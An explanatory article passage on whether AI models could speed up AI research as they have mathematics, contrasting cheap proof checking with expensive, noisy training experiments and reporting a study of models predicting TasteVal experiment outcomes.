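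### Would the same methods work for AI research?

OpenAI wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. Greenblatt considers machine learning much shallower than mathematics, so he might expect a model that can settle famous conjectures to think of training ideas easily. It may be harder to find out which of those ideas work.

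A computer can check a formal proof cheaply and conclusively. An AI experiment uses chip time and gives a noisy result that may not hold in a larger run. Suppose one candidate idea in 10,000 is excellent. In mathematics, a company searching for it mostly pays for the model's thinking. In AI research, if every candidate needs the 40 chip-hours that TasteVal allows, at its price of $2.50 an hour, testing all of them costs $1 million. If each test has to be a thousand times larger, the cost is $1 billion. A search that is practical in mathematics can therefore be far too expensive in AI research, even when the model is equally good at producing ideas in both.

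Better predictions would narrow this gap, because a researcher who can foresee the result of an experiment does not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal, given a description of each experiment and the results of earlier ones. The best models had closed about half the distance between the accuracy of simply guessing the previous score and the limit set by random variation. If the trend since April 2024 continues, models will close 90% of that distance by about October 2030. These were small experiments, and predicting how a method will behave in a full training run may be considerably harder.
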